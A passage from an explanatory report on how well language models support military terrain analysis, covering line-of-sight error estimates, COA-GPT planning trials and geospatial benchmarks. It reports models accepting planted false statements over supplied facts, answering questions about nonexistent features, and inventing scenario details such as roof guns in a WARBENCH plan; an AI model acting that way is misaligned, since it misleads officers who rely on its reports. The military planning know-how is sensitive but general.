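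The earth's curvature slightly reduces the clearance. The ground bulges above a straight line between two points by the product of the distances to each end, divided by twice the earth's radius. Here that is 2,500 × 1,500 / 12,742,000, or 0.3 meters. Air also bends light slightly toward the ground, which offsets part of the bulge. *Who sees the sea?* (Rojo, 2026), a working paper that computes sea views for 158,060 buildings on Spain's southern coast, reduces the curvature by 13 percent for this reason. These effects matter little over 4 kilometers, but over 20 kilometers, with a ridge halfway, the bulge is 7.8 meters before the reduction, nearly as much as the whole clearance in the example.

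An eye height of 1.6 meters raises the line of sight over the ridge by 0.6 meters, and aiming at the top of a 2.4-meter vehicle raises it by another 1.5 meters.

The formula tests one point at a time. A line of sight is clear only if every point along it passes, so software repeats the calculation at short intervals. An officer using heights recalled by a language model has to choose which points to ask about, and so must already know where the ridges are.

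### From height errors to a probability

If the three heights have independent errors with the same standard deviation s, the errors combine by their squares, each weighted by its factor in the formula. The standard deviation of the clearance is

s × √(1 + t² + (1 − t)²),

which for t = 0.625 is 1.24 × s. If the errors also follow a bell curve, and the staff has nothing else to go on, the probability that the line is really clear depends on how many of these standard deviations fit into 8.25 meters.

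The table compares four sources of heights. For the most precise, it uses the data provider's stated accuracy for most of the official Polish grid in *Searching point patterns in point clouds describing local topography* (2026). The 5-meter value for a coarser grid is an assumption.

| Source of the heights | s | Standard deviation of the clearance | Probability that the line is clear | Clearance needed for 95% confidence |
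|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish 1 m grid | 0.15 m | 0.19 m | Nearly 100% | 0.3 m |
| Coarser grid | 5 m | 6.2 m | 91% | 10 m |
| GPT-4o, Austrian test | 344 m | 426 m | 51% | 700 m |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Austrian test | 394 m | 488 m | 51% | 802 m |

With recalled heights, the line-of-sight calculation is no more accurate than a coin toss. It still gives the clearance to two decimal places, as 8.25 meters, and an officer who sees only that result can't tell which row of the table it came from.

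The height of the ridge matters most because it has a weight of 1 in the formula, against 0.625 for the target and 0.375 for the observer. It accounts for about 65 percent of the squared error. A staff that can get only one reliable height, for example from a soldier with an altimeter, should get the ridge's. Reliable heights for the observer and target help much less. If the order supplies both and only the ridge's height comes from GPT-4o's memory, the probability stays at 51 percent.

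### Errors that all three heights share

The 51 percent is only an illustration, because the three errors may not be independent. If GPT-4o puts the post, the junction and the ridge all 114 meters too low, the sight line and the ridge both drop by 114 meters, and the clearance is still 8.25 meters. Any error common to the three heights cancels, because the weights of the observer and the target add up to 1 and the ridge has a weight of −1.

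Errors in neighboring places may well be similar. A model that underestimates the height of a whole valley would do so at all three points. Abbasi and colleagues could not observe this, because their points lay 10 kilometers apart and the entire 4-kilometer sight line fits inside one of their cells. A test would have to compare the model's height differences between points a few kilometers apart with those in the official data.

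However, the line-of-sight judgment in the example would be reliable only if the three points shared almost all of their error. If 99 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in GPT-4o's errors were common to all three points, each height would still have its own error, with a standard deviation of about 34 meters, and the probability of a clear line would be only 58 percent. Raising that probability to 75 percent would require individual errors below about 10 meters.

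A model may also smooth out the terrain. Truong and colleagues found that shifting coordinates by up to a kilometer hardly changed how well models named places. If the same is true of heights, a model could give nearly the same height for the junction, the ridge and the post, perhaps close to the valley's average. The calculation would then not show whether the ridge blocks the line of sight.

Soldiers commonly name hills after their heights, so an order often allows a rough local test. If it mentions Hills 286, 310 and 342, an officer can give the model the three positions without the names, ask for the heights, and compare the answers with the names. The differences in height matter more than the heights themselves, since an error common to all three hills doesn't affect sight lines. If the model puts Hill 286 above Hill 342, its heights are of no use for sight lines in that area.

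### What can go wrong on the map

A computer check with a good elevation model makes much smaller errors, but it can still be wrong by more than 8 meters. The grid itself is often a minor cause of these errors. The Polish provider states an accuracy of 15 centimeters for most of the 52 map sections in the study, 20 centimeters for three and 50 centimeters for one. Rojo compared two grids from Spain's national mapping agency, one with a height every 5 meters and one with a height every 25 meters. The coarser grid lay a median of 0.6 meters above the finer one, and for nine cells in ten the difference was between −3.7 and 5.0 meters. An s of 5 meters is therefore rather pessimistic for ground like that.

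If an officer looks up the wrong spot on a hillside, that mistake can cause a larger height error than the elevation model does. On a 20 percent slope, the ground can differ by 20 meters across the 100-meter square of a six-digit grid reference, more than twice the clearance in the example.

Trees are a larger problem. A stand of 15-meter pines on the ridge would block the view to the junction, and whether the software accounts for them depends on the type of elevation model. A surface model records the tops of trees and buildings, while a terrain model records bare ground. *The Zhamanshin Impact Event* (2026), a study of a crater in Kazakhstan, lists the widely used NASADEM, TanDEM-X and EarthDEM among the surface models and a grid from NASA's GEDI laser among the terrain models. It then uses the common abbreviation DEM for both, which causes no problems in a crater with little vegetation.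 A staff in wooded country needs to find out which kind it has.

Either kind of model can mislead. A terrain model would wrongly show a clear line of sight from the post through the pines. A surface model would correctly block the line at the ridge, but if the post is in a wood, the software may place the observer on top of the canopy, with a view that nobody on the ground has.

Rojo's results show how much trees can change a line-of-sight analysis. In a part of Marbella with 5,231 residential buildings, 57 percent had some view of the sea from the ground floor when the software included only terrain and registered buildings. The figure fell to 12 percent with trees added as solid obstacles, and to 35 percent with trees at half their height, a rough allowance for gaps in the foliage. The true figure is probably somewhere in that range. Trees can block the view of a platoon watching from ground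 level in the same way.

Data also go out of date. Rojo's vegetation layer was about ten years old. The laser survey detected more than half of the building parts from each year from 2010 to 2015, but only 2 to 23 percent of those from each year since 2016. A third of what the survey classed as buildings lay more than 2 meters from any building in the property register. These were walls, sheds and pergolas, along with some misclassified points. Such structures could hide a soldier or block a sight line close to the ground.

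The choice of software mattered least. When Rojo ran his own program and a standard one on the same surface, they agreed on 99.8 percent of 5,160 sight lines. This is good evidence that both programs did the geometry correctly, but not that the surface was accurate. Visibility programs do differ in how they estimate the ground between grid points and how often they sample the line, and Rojo cites 1990s research in which different methods gave different results.

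### Which observation claims can rest on recalled heights

Recalled heights work best for showing that high ground blocks a view. If two villages stand at 600 and 800 meters with a mountain range 2,000 meters high halfway between them, the sight line reaches the range at 700 meters, which is 1,300 meters below the top. Even with GPT-4o's errors, that is about three standard deviations of the error in the clearance, so the villages very likely can't see each other. This is a little less certain than a bell curve suggests, because Gemini's two worst errors were more than four standard deviations from its average, which a bell curve would hardly ever produce in 840 points.

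A claim that the view is clear needs more support, since one obstacle anywhere on the line refutes it and the sight line comes close to the ground near its ends. The line from a 2,400-meter summit to a village at 600 meters, 6 kilometers away, is 900 meters above the village's level halfway along. But 500 meters short of the village it is only 150 meters above that level, and a spur that high could hide the houses. Recalled heights can support the general statement that the summit looks out over the valley, but not the statement that a platoon there can see the road into the village.

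In rolling country, the heights a model recalls are almost useless for judging line of sight. The ground around Hill 310 might vary by 100 meters, and GPT-4o's typical error in Austria was more than three times that. A photograph may be more useful, because line of sight works in both directions. If a picture taken from the bridge shows the top of Hill 310, an observer at that spot on the hill can see the bridge, unless trees or buildings have since blocked the view.

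## COA-GPT: planning from a written description of the terrain (2024 to 2026)

A staff can avoid relying on a model's memory for heights and positions by describing the terrain in the prompt. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, did this with COA-GPT, a system in which a language model drafts courses of action. They tested it on a battle in the video game StarCraft II and described the ground to the model in three sentences. Because the description is so short, a reader can easily see which parts of a plan a staff can check against the prompt and which parts need knowledge of the ground.

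### A river and four bridges

The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, comes from earlier Army research. An American task force must cross the Thar Thar Wadi from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion East. It has 16 units: nine of armor, three of mechanized infantry, two of aviation, a mortar and a scout. The game's own software controls the enemy's 17 units. They defend fixed positions at the three main crossings, while an aviation unit patrols between the crossings.

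The terrain text describes a map split by a north-south river with four bridges, and gives each bridge's name and exit coordinates. The mission statement puts the objective at x = 200, y = 89, so a reader can calculate the straight-line distance from each exit to the objective.

| Bridge | Exit (x, y) | Distance to the objective, in map units |
|---|---|---|
| Bobcat | 75, 26 | 140 |
| Wolf | 76, 128 | 130 |
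| Bear | 81, 179 | 149 |
| Lion | 82, 211 | 170 |

The prompt also contained a few lines of doctrine, the type and position of every unit, and two commands. One command sent a unit to a coordinate and had it fight whatever it met on the way, and the other had it engage a particular enemy unit. Within seconds, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a plan that gave each unit one command, which it followed until the battle ended.

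Human evaluators could ask for changes in plain text. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments for every plan. In the first, they told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. In the second, they sent only the scout to Bridge Bobcat and split the other ground units into two groups to move toward the enemy's two artillery units. Some runs used GPT-4 Vision instead and added a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

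### The 2024 results

A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Even without the evaluators' comments, the text-only plans scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, including one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Plans made with the image matched the earlier methods but did not beat them until the evaluators' comments improved them. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent lower on average than a human expert, who played 15 games with mouse and keyboard and could change commands throughout.

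COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after the comments. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit got a single command at the start.

Each version produced only five plans. The team ran each plan ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs amount to little more than five separate results. The effect of the image is unclear because the runs with an image used a different model. Some of the improvement after the comments came from the people who wrote them, since the second comment is itself a fairly detailed plan. The scoring rules, as the paper describes them, give no points for seizing the objective.

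### The 2026 trial at Fort Irwin

The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT's part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29. The laboratory published the article on July 24, during the experiment, and it contains no measurements. It describes planning times falling from days or hours to seconds. The 2024 paper gives seconds as the time needed to generate a draft and allows a few minutes more for a commander's comments. Neither figure includes time to check the draft against the terrain.

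The main change since 2024 is how people give the system instructions. Leaders at several headquarters can now draw on a shared map, using an interface developed with the company Hyssos Tech. A drawn arrow has coordinates, which avoids the problem of an officer at Fort Polk saying "here" into a headset. The article doesn't mention elevation, soil or vegetation data, so readers can't tell whether COA-GPT now receives more information about the ground than it did in 2024.

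### Fidelity to the description

A plan is faithful to the description if everything it uses appears in the prompt at the same location. Checking this requires only the prompt, and a short program can do most of the checking. For COA-GPT, the program would confirm that each friendly unit has exactly one command, that every target is on the enemy list, and that every bridge named in the plan is one of the four in the prompt, with the right coordinates.

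The program would find an error in the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich gave the model as a template. The entry for an aviation unit contains a command that starts with the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit. A model that copied the pattern would give orders to the wrong unit.

One COA-GPT plan, Operation Multiple Bridges, is summarized as securing bridgeheads across the river at several locations and then making a concentrated attack on Lion East, with support from mechanized infantry and aviation. The river, the objective and both types of unit are in the prompt, so the summary passes a check against it. But the summary doesn't name any bridge, so there are no coordinates to compare. It also describes two phases, although each unit gets only one command. A unit sent to hold a bridge would stay there, and nothing would make the attacking units wait until the bridgeheads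 were secure.

The plan that resulted from the two comments gives a reader more to check.

| Element of the revised plan | What the prompt contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation | Two friendly aviation units, one hostile | Consistent |
| The remaining ground units move toward the enemy's artillery in two groups | 13 other ground units, two hostile artillery units | Consistent, and all 16 units have a task |
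| The scout secures the northern bridge | Four bridges with coordinates, but no direction for the y-axis | Consistent only if y increases toward the south |

The last row needs explanation. Bobcat is the northern bridge and has the lowest y value, so y increases toward the south, as on a computer screen. On a military map the second number increases toward the north, so an officer used to such maps would put Bobcat at the southern end of the river. The prompt doesn't settle which way the y axis runs. It places the objective in the "top right corner" of the map, but a y value of 89 is well away from any corner in either case.

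A command to move toward the artillery gives only a destination, and the game finds the route. The plan therefore doesn't say where 13 of the 16 units will cross the river, so the program would have no bridge to check for them. A staff that wants to check a plan like this should require the model to name a crossing for every unit.

Even a named crossing can be a poor choice. Bridge Lion shares a name with Objective Lion East but is the furthest of the four crossings from it. A plan that sent the tanks there because of the name would still pass, since the bridge is real and its coordinates are correct.

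### Fidelity to the ground

A plan fits the terrain if the force could carry it out there. The three sentences about TigerClaw have no information about height, cover, the slope of the banks or how much weight the bridges can bear. They also lack a scale, so nobody can convert map units into kilometers or marching time.

COA-GPT's instructions nevertheless require each plan to include an explanation of why it is feasible within the available time, space and resources. The model has to write this explanation even when the prompt gives no basis for it, and, like most terrain judgments in prose, the explanation doesn't show what evidence is missing.

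An M1A2 Abrams tank weighs roughly 70 tons. If Bridge Wolf could carry only 40 tons, a plan that sent the armor across it would fail even though it matched the prompt. Simulating the plan in the game wouldn't expose the problem, because the game's bridges, as the paper describes them, have no load limits.

The word "river" in the prompt is also an interpretation. Goecks and Waytowich introduce the obstacle as a wadi, a valley or streambed that may be dry for much of the year. If this one were dry, with gentle banks and firm soil, tanks could cross between the bridges and bypass the defenders. After heavy rain, the bridges might be the only way over. Because the prompt calls it a river, a model has no reason to consider a dry crossing.

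A correct calculation can also lead to the wrong choice of route when ground data is missing. One friendly armor unit in the paper starts at (12, 203). Its straight-line route to the objective is 222 units long by Bridge Bear, 229 by Wolf and 240 by Lion. An officer can confirm these distances from the prompt. But the route by Bear is only 3 percent shorter than the one by Wolf, and one marsh on the eastern bank could easily cancel that advantage.

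### WARBENCH and complex terrain

A larger test suggests that models plan less well in difficult terrain. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the terrain described in text. It scored each plan's "decision quality" from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for four of the models.

| Terrain (number of scenarios) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
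|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or desert (18) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Mixed or coastal (32) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Mountain or forest (58) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Urban (28) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

All nine models did worst in cities and best in the open. Li and colleagues attribute this to civilians, protected buildings and restricted lines of sight, which give a model more to consider. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The gap between evenly matched and very unequal forces was even larger, at 0.95 against 0.76 for Claude. If more of the urban scenarios involved unequal forces, that imbalance would explain some of the apparent effect of terrain, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

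The scoring is another reason for caution. Decision quality is the sum of points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, and none of these four criteria mentions terrain. A plan that sends vehicles up an impassable slope loses points only if the judge notices the error and counts it under one of them. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are also among the nine language models being tested.

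Li and colleagues compared the three judge models with human experts on 27 scenarios, but only on whether a plan broke the laws of war. The models agreed with the experts in 85 to 93 percent of cases. They report no such check of the decision-quality scores, and the experts who designed the checklists were specialists in military law. The finding that plans for cities and mountains were worse is therefore best read as the three models' judgment.

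WARBENCH can't measure how closely a model's output matches the real terrain. The team replaced the names of countries and places to protect sensitive information and prevent misuse, so readers can't look up the locations on a map.

A reader can still check a plan against the prompt, and the one full answer in the paper shows why this is useful. The prompt describes an enemy-held, six-floor office building that shares a walled courtyard with a hospital, and it puts the enemy's heavy weapons on floors four to six. DeepSeek's plan calls for tricking the enemy into moving guns off the roof and includes a hypothetical in which an armed vehicle explodes in the courtyard. The prompt mentions no guns on the roof or vehicles in the courtyard. Li and colleagues' criticism of the plan also refers to vehicles parked in the shared courtyard, so they seem to have mistaken a detail the model made up for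 part of their own scenario.

They also tested the effect of missing information by deleting sentences from the prompts. Claude's average fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences deleted, and to 0.52 with 60 percent deleted. Models that had lost the terrain details but still had the troop numbers often just compared the numbers, and they did not reliably ask for what was missing. Supplying facts generally helps models answer questions about places, but a staff can't count on a model to point out that a fact is missing, such as a bridge's load limit.

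### A military criticism and a reply

Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, criticizes COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He compares its scoring to the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam, because it rewards destroyed units and leaves out the will to fight, chance and long-term consequences. He also objects to its "closed ontology", a world in which the model has the exact position of every unit and every loss counts the same. He warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect in the simulation but don't transfer to a real battle.

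The scoring is easier to defend than he allows. Goecks and Waytowich used it to compare several methods on one scenario, and a simple score applied equally to all of them is reasonable for that purpose. They also list a more realistic enemy as future work. His criticism applies more strongly to their conclusion that COA-GPT closely matches expert humans, because they tested one map and one human expert.

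COA-GPT's plans fit the simulated world because the prompt describes nothing else, so a better description could improve them. Overfitting is not quite the right term for this either, because it means learning training examples too closely, and COA-GPT did not train on TigerClaw. That risk is greater for the older method with its 112,000 practice battles.

Gallitelli sees a large advantage in speed, since a staff usually has time to compare two or three courses of action and COA-GPT could generate dozens. Because all of these plans depend on the same four bridges, an engineer can inspect the bridges once and correct the description, and the model can then rewrite every plan in a few minutes. This works only for features that the description already includes. If it leaves out a ford, all the plans will probably leave it out too, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

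## MultiGlobeQA and map-reading tests: what supplied facts, tools and map images add (2026)

COA-GPT had to plan from three sentences about the terrain, but a staff without maps can often get a little more, such as ten minutes of network access, a list of coordinates from the next headquarters, or a phone picture of a map sheet. In tests from 2025 and 2026, correct facts helped models most, especially when the models could also run code. A picture of a map was far more useful to a person than to a model.

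### From memory to correct facts

Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGlobeQA*, generated 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories. They filled question templates with places from three geographic databases and computed each answer by querying the data. Typical questions are about the distance between two villages or the regions a road crosses, and none are about height or line of sight.

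The team ran four models on a subset with 4,979 answerable questions. Three are open models that fit on a single data-center graphics card, and the fourth is Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Code" means the model could write and run short programs.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
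|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| Memory and step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| Web search and code | 22.6 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 27.2 |
| A geographic database and code | 44.3 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 29.5 |
| Correct facts in the prompt | 35.6 | 8.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Correct facts and code | 61.6 | 55.0 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question would score 28.8 percent. No model beat that from memory or with web search, partly because the models often gave no answer. Step-by-step reasoning again made little difference, changing scores by less than two points.

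Models that score badly from memory do not all pose the same risk, because some answer far fewer questions than others. Qwen3.5-35B answered about 7 percent of the questions from memory and gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 94 percent and gave about 71 wrong answers per 100.

Even with correct facts and code, the models answered only 62 to 80 percent of the questions, and 18 to 27 percent of those answers were wrong. Some answers were missing because the supplied facts exceeded the model's text limit, which happened with Qwen3.5-35B on one question in five. A staff with a small local model should therefore send it only the facts about the relevant places.

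Böckling and colleagues conclude that computation, rather than access to facts, was the main limit on the models they tested. They could not afford to test the strongest models and don't rule out that those would do better.

### Which questions the facts settle

With correct facts and code, the four models averaged 94 percent accuracy on coordinate questions, 89 percent on direction, 25 percent on shape and 13 percent on grid cells.

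A coordinate question asks for the latitude and longitude of a named place, or for the box that encloses it. When the facts are in the prompt, answering may take little more than copying. The scoring accepts a point up to 10 kilometers away, so the 94 percent score is weak evidence that a model can locate a ford accurately. For short distances the tolerance is half a kilometer, so an answer of 1.1 kilometers from Hill 310 to the bridge would pass when the true distance is 1.5.

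The grid-cell questions require the model to work out a cell's code in H3 or S2, two systems that divide the globe into numbered cells. The 13 percent figure doesn't apply to these codes because they aren't military grid references, though the models in GPSBench also converted coordinates poorly.

The shape questions, which cover an area's perimeter and whether one area is larger or more compact than another, matter more for terrain. Finding the narrowest point of a valley also requires working with the whole outline, so a model with a correct list of boundary points might still get the width of a mobility corridor wrong.

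The models scored higher on high-income countries than on low-income ones even when they were given facts. The difference was 1 to 6 points when they answered from memory and 4 to 9 points when they had correct facts and code. The databases supplied about twice as many facts per question for high-income countries, so Böckling and colleagues can't say whether the models did worse on low-income countries because they knew less about them or because they were given fewer facts. An army using a model in a poorly mapped country would face both problems.

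### What a list of coordinates adds

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, tested recall and reasoning separately, using 1,000 places from Wikipedia. When three open models had to locate a place from its name and country, their average errors ranged from 215 to 333 kilometers. The average errors fell to 36, 83 and 92 kilometers when the models instead got a description without the place's name, such as "midway between" two towns, along with the towns' coordinates. Masis and O'Connor report "less than 35km" for this second test in their text, but the lowest of the three averages in their table is 36.

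Some of the improvement came from the description. Qwen2.5-72B's error was 115 kilometers with the description alone and 36 with the coordinates added. But Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, did better without the coordinates, with an error of 69 kilometers instead of 92.

The quality of the list mattered. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task was off by an average of 28 kilometers with the towns' correct coordinates and 152 kilometers with coordinates from Google's place-name search. If someone at the next headquarters looks up a village and picks one with the same name in another province, the model will start from the wrong location, even if its reasoning is correct. Comparing two or three entries in the list with the order would catch many such mistakes.

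Even 36 kilometers is too far off to find a ford. The description has to refer to something close by, as in "400 meters downstream of the bridge at 430746", and an officer can then plot the ford without a model.

### Asking about a ford that does not exist

MultiGlobeQA contains 3,589 questions with false premises, which a good answer would reject. Böckling and colleagues made them by changing answerable questions so that their assumptions no longer hold, for example by asking which café a road passes when it passes none. Similarly, an officer might ask how deep the ford below the mill village is when there is no ford.

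Reported rates cover two of the models when each could query a geographic database. Qwen3.5-27B declined 85.7 percent of the questions with false premises and 13.6 percent of comparable answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash declined 63.2 and 33.9 percent, respectively. Wrong answers are not reported separately, but the models did not decline the remaining 14 and 37 percent of the false-premise questions, and any answer that accepts a false premise is wrong. The rates include only runs that finished, and Qwen3.5-27B finished 56 percent of its database questions.

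These rates give a rough idea of how far to trust an answer about a ford. If half the fords an officer asks about exist, and Gemini 3 Flash gives an answer, the chance that the ford is real is

0.661 / (0.661 + 0.368) = 64 percent.

The figure for Qwen3.5-27B is 86 percent. If the officer takes the fords from a model's own draft, and only one in five exists, the figures fall to 31 and 60 percent. Results can be worse without a database. In four of the 20 combinations of model and condition, all without retrieval, the model declined answerable questions more often than false ones.

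A refusal isn't proof either, because Böckling and colleagues computed their answers from a fixed copy of each database. A ford missing from that copy counts as nonexistent, even if a farmer drives through it every week.

The officer can reduce the risk by asking questions that don't assume a ford exists. For example, "List every ford recorded within 2 kilometers of the bridge, with its source" lets the model return an empty list, while "How deep is the ford?" encourages it to give a depth even if there is no ford.

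### Whether the model keeps to the facts it was given

A model may stop relying on correct facts it has been given. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave 11 open models a short brief of computed figures about one neighborhood in each of Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. Some ran both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 16 configurations. Perez instructed the models to treat the brief as the source of truth. Each conversation had three questions, and the third contained a false statement that the brief contradicted. Perez ran every conversation ten times.

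The false statement about Chicago praised the easy walk to supermarkets, but the brief listed 119 shops and services and no supermarkets. In the Paris case, Perez called a very dense district calm and low-density. In the Hanoi case, he said hardly anyone lives in the Old Quarter, though the brief gave a population of 7,131 in 0.18 square kilometers. A model scored a full point for rejecting the statement with evidence from the brief and half a point for hedging. Pooled over all configurations, the scores were 65 percent of the maximum for Chicago, 43 percent for Paris and 14 percent for Hanoi.

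The models did worst where the false statement was most plausible. The Old Quarter is full of shops and tourists, and the brief contained a general warning that resident counts can be low in commercial areas. Many models turned this warning into a finding about the Old Quarter and attributed it to the brief. A model might make the same mistake with the statement in an engineer annex that fords in the region "can be impassable after rain", and report that one particular ford is impassable.

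A model could read the brief correctly and still answer wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B stated twice that the Chicago brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 4 out of 30 over the three cities, and its successor Gemma 4, at the same size, scored about 23. The reasoning mode made answers take 2.6 to 4.6 times as long and did not consistently improve them.

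Perez used another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, to label the answers. Its labels matched a human's on 85 percent of individual claims in a sample, with the lowest agreement on the trap question. The percentages are rough because the test had only three sites, with one false statement per site. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to a unit choosing one for a laptop, since Perez ran all of them in a compressed form that suits a single ordinary graphics card.

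A staff can repeat the test on its own model without a map. An officer gives the model the order, then remarks that the second bridge at the mill village will be useful, although the order shows no second bridge there. The test needs about ten fresh conversations, because some models rejected the false statement in one run and accepted it in the next. If the model accepts the bridge in several of them, it is unsuitable for checking a colleague's assumptions about the ground.

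### Letting the model search and compute

With a live connection, a staff could use a GIS agent, a model that looks for facts itself by calling mapping software. Perez describes LLM-Geo, a 2023 prototype in which GPT-4 chains mapping operations, and GIS Copilot, which works inside the free program QGIS. He objects that whenever the model decides what to compute, its weak spatial reasoning affects which operations it chooses. In his own system, fixed code does the computing and the model only interprets the resulting numbers.

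MultiGlobeQA supports part of this objection. With a live database, the models reached only 49 to 72 percent of the accuracy they had with correct facts and code. Böckling and colleagues attribute the shortfall to picking the wrong place and writing poor queries. Each model had ten steps per question, and the two Qwen models ran out on 44 and 59 percent of the database questions and on more than 60 percent with web search. Qwen3.5-27B also processed about six times as much text per question when it had to search as when it had the facts. Searches that find nothing could easily use up ten minutes of connection.

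A model can run code offline once the facts are on the machine. Adding code execution to correct facts raised the open models' scores by 20 to 47 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 3 points, because it already did most of the arithmetic without code.

A GIS agent's output is also easier to check than prose if it lists its inputs. For a line of sight from Hill 310 to the bridge, these are the two grid references, the heights of the observer and target, the elevation model, and whether that model includes trees. An officer can compare the grid references with the order in a minute and catch a correct calculation made from the wrong hill, an error that the result alone would not show.

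### Reading a map image

In *FRIEDA*, Pyo, Jiao and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 500 questions about maps from 210 public documents, such as geological surveys and planning reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 38.2 percent correct, and GPT-5 got 37.2 percent. People averaged 84.9 percent, but that score is somewhat inflated because the team kept a question only if at least two of its three annotators agreed with the official answer.

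| Question about the map | Terrain claim it resembles | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between two features | The mill village is south-east of the bridge | 71.6% | 91.8% |
| Whether one area lies inside another | The whole wood is on restricted ground | 35.3% | 88.1% |
| Whether two areas share a border | The marsh reaches the edge of the village | 33.8% | 89.0% |
| Whether features cross or overlap | The route crosses a stream | 31.3% | 85.5% |
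| Distance from the map scale | The corridor is 1.5 kilometers wide | 27.5% | 78.3% |

Direction scoring is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if it is the right compass point or either neighbor. Random guessing among eight directions would be marked correct 37.5 percent of the time. A distance counts as correct if it is within 20 percent of the true value.

Misreading the legend caused about a quarter of Gemini's errors, more than any other mistake. Models missed 84.5 percent of the questions that an annotator had also missed, so an officer who is stuck on a map can expect little help from them.

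*CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler skills on images from the public map OpenStreetMap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the strongest overall. It identified 82 percent of point symbols, such as the sign for a restaurant, but only 39 percent of area symbols and 41 percent of line symbols, where guessing would get about 20 percent. An obstacle overlay consists largely of woods, marshes, rivers and embankments, which maps show as areas or lines.

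The model also correctly identified whether a type of feature was present on a map 84 percent of the time. It mostly counted correctly when there were one or two items, but tended to undercount when there were more. If it also undercounted contour lines, a steep slope would look gentler than it is. Ung and colleagues did not test this, because they used counts of shops and car parks, and OpenStreetMap's standard map has no contours.

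Finding a route was the hardest task. OpenAI's o3, the best model at this task, gave the shortest route between two markers in 33.8 percent of cases. Only 37.8 percent of its routes connected the markers.

MapEval, an older benchmark of 700 multiple-choice questions on places in 54 countries, gave similar results. Perez reports that none of 30 models scored above 67 percent and that all were more than 20 points behind people. According to Ung and colleagues, models did worse with map images than with the relevant facts as text. All these map-reading results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

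### Checking a draft against a photographed sheet

On this evidence, a model can do only a small part of the checking. It can read place names from the map sheet and look for a marked bridge that the draft leaves out, and it will usually get a direction roughly right. It is not reliable on how wide the ground is, whether a route crosses a stream, or where a marsh ends, and these claims decide whether a force can move. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can judge height or slope from a map.

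The draft can also bias the check. If an officer pastes in "The wood reaches the river" and asks the model to confirm it against the photograph, the sentence acts much like Perez's false statements. A safer check is to start a new conversation without the draft, ask what lies between the wood and the river, and then compare the answer with the draft.

Several close photographs of a map are better than one of the whole sheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly located a marker on 74 percent of the closest map views and 47 percent of the widest. Each photograph needs the legend and scale bar beside it. The benchmark maps were clean digital images, and a creased sheet under a flashlight is presumably harder to read.

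But an officer who has the map sheet can usually do the check faster and better in person, for example by measuring with a ruler whether a corridor is wide enough for a battalion.

### What to request first

If the connection may last only long enough for one message, the staff should use it to ask a geospatial cell at a higher headquarters about the two or three recalled claims that would wreck the plan if false. The questions should include grid references, such as "Can an observer at 421758 see the bridge at 430746?" and "Can tanks ford the river within 2 kilometers of that bridge?" The cell has the data and software to answer in a few lines. Its answer should include the source and date of the data, and whether the elevation model includes tree height.

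Next, the staff should ask for the heights along the sight lines that matter. At one height every 30 meters, a 4-kilometer line needs about 134 numbers, which fit in a long text message. An officer or a short offline program can test them with the clearance formula. The staff should then ask for a list of crossings with grid references, load limits and dates. If the model will use the list, plain sentences may work better than a data file. Qwen3.5-27B scored 8.6 points higher when it received the same facts as prose.

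An elevation grid of a 10-kilometer square at 30-meter spacing has about 111,000 heights, or roughly 220 kilobytes at two bytes each, while a phone picture of a map sheet often takes several megabytes. If someone on the staff has software that can open the grid, it is worth requesting before the picture. Otherwise it is better to request the picture first, and it should go to the officers, who can describe to the model in words what they read on the map.

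## Checking one terrain paragraph by hand: a worked example

Before a staff spends its one message on a question about the ground, it can work out by hand which sentences in a draft need the message. The paragraph below is an invented example, and so are the valley and the order behind it, but a model with an order and no map could easily write it:

"Hill 412 overlooks the bridge 4 km to the southeast. The stream can be forded throughout. The wood north of the road gives cover to a company. The valley road is the only battalion avenue of approach."

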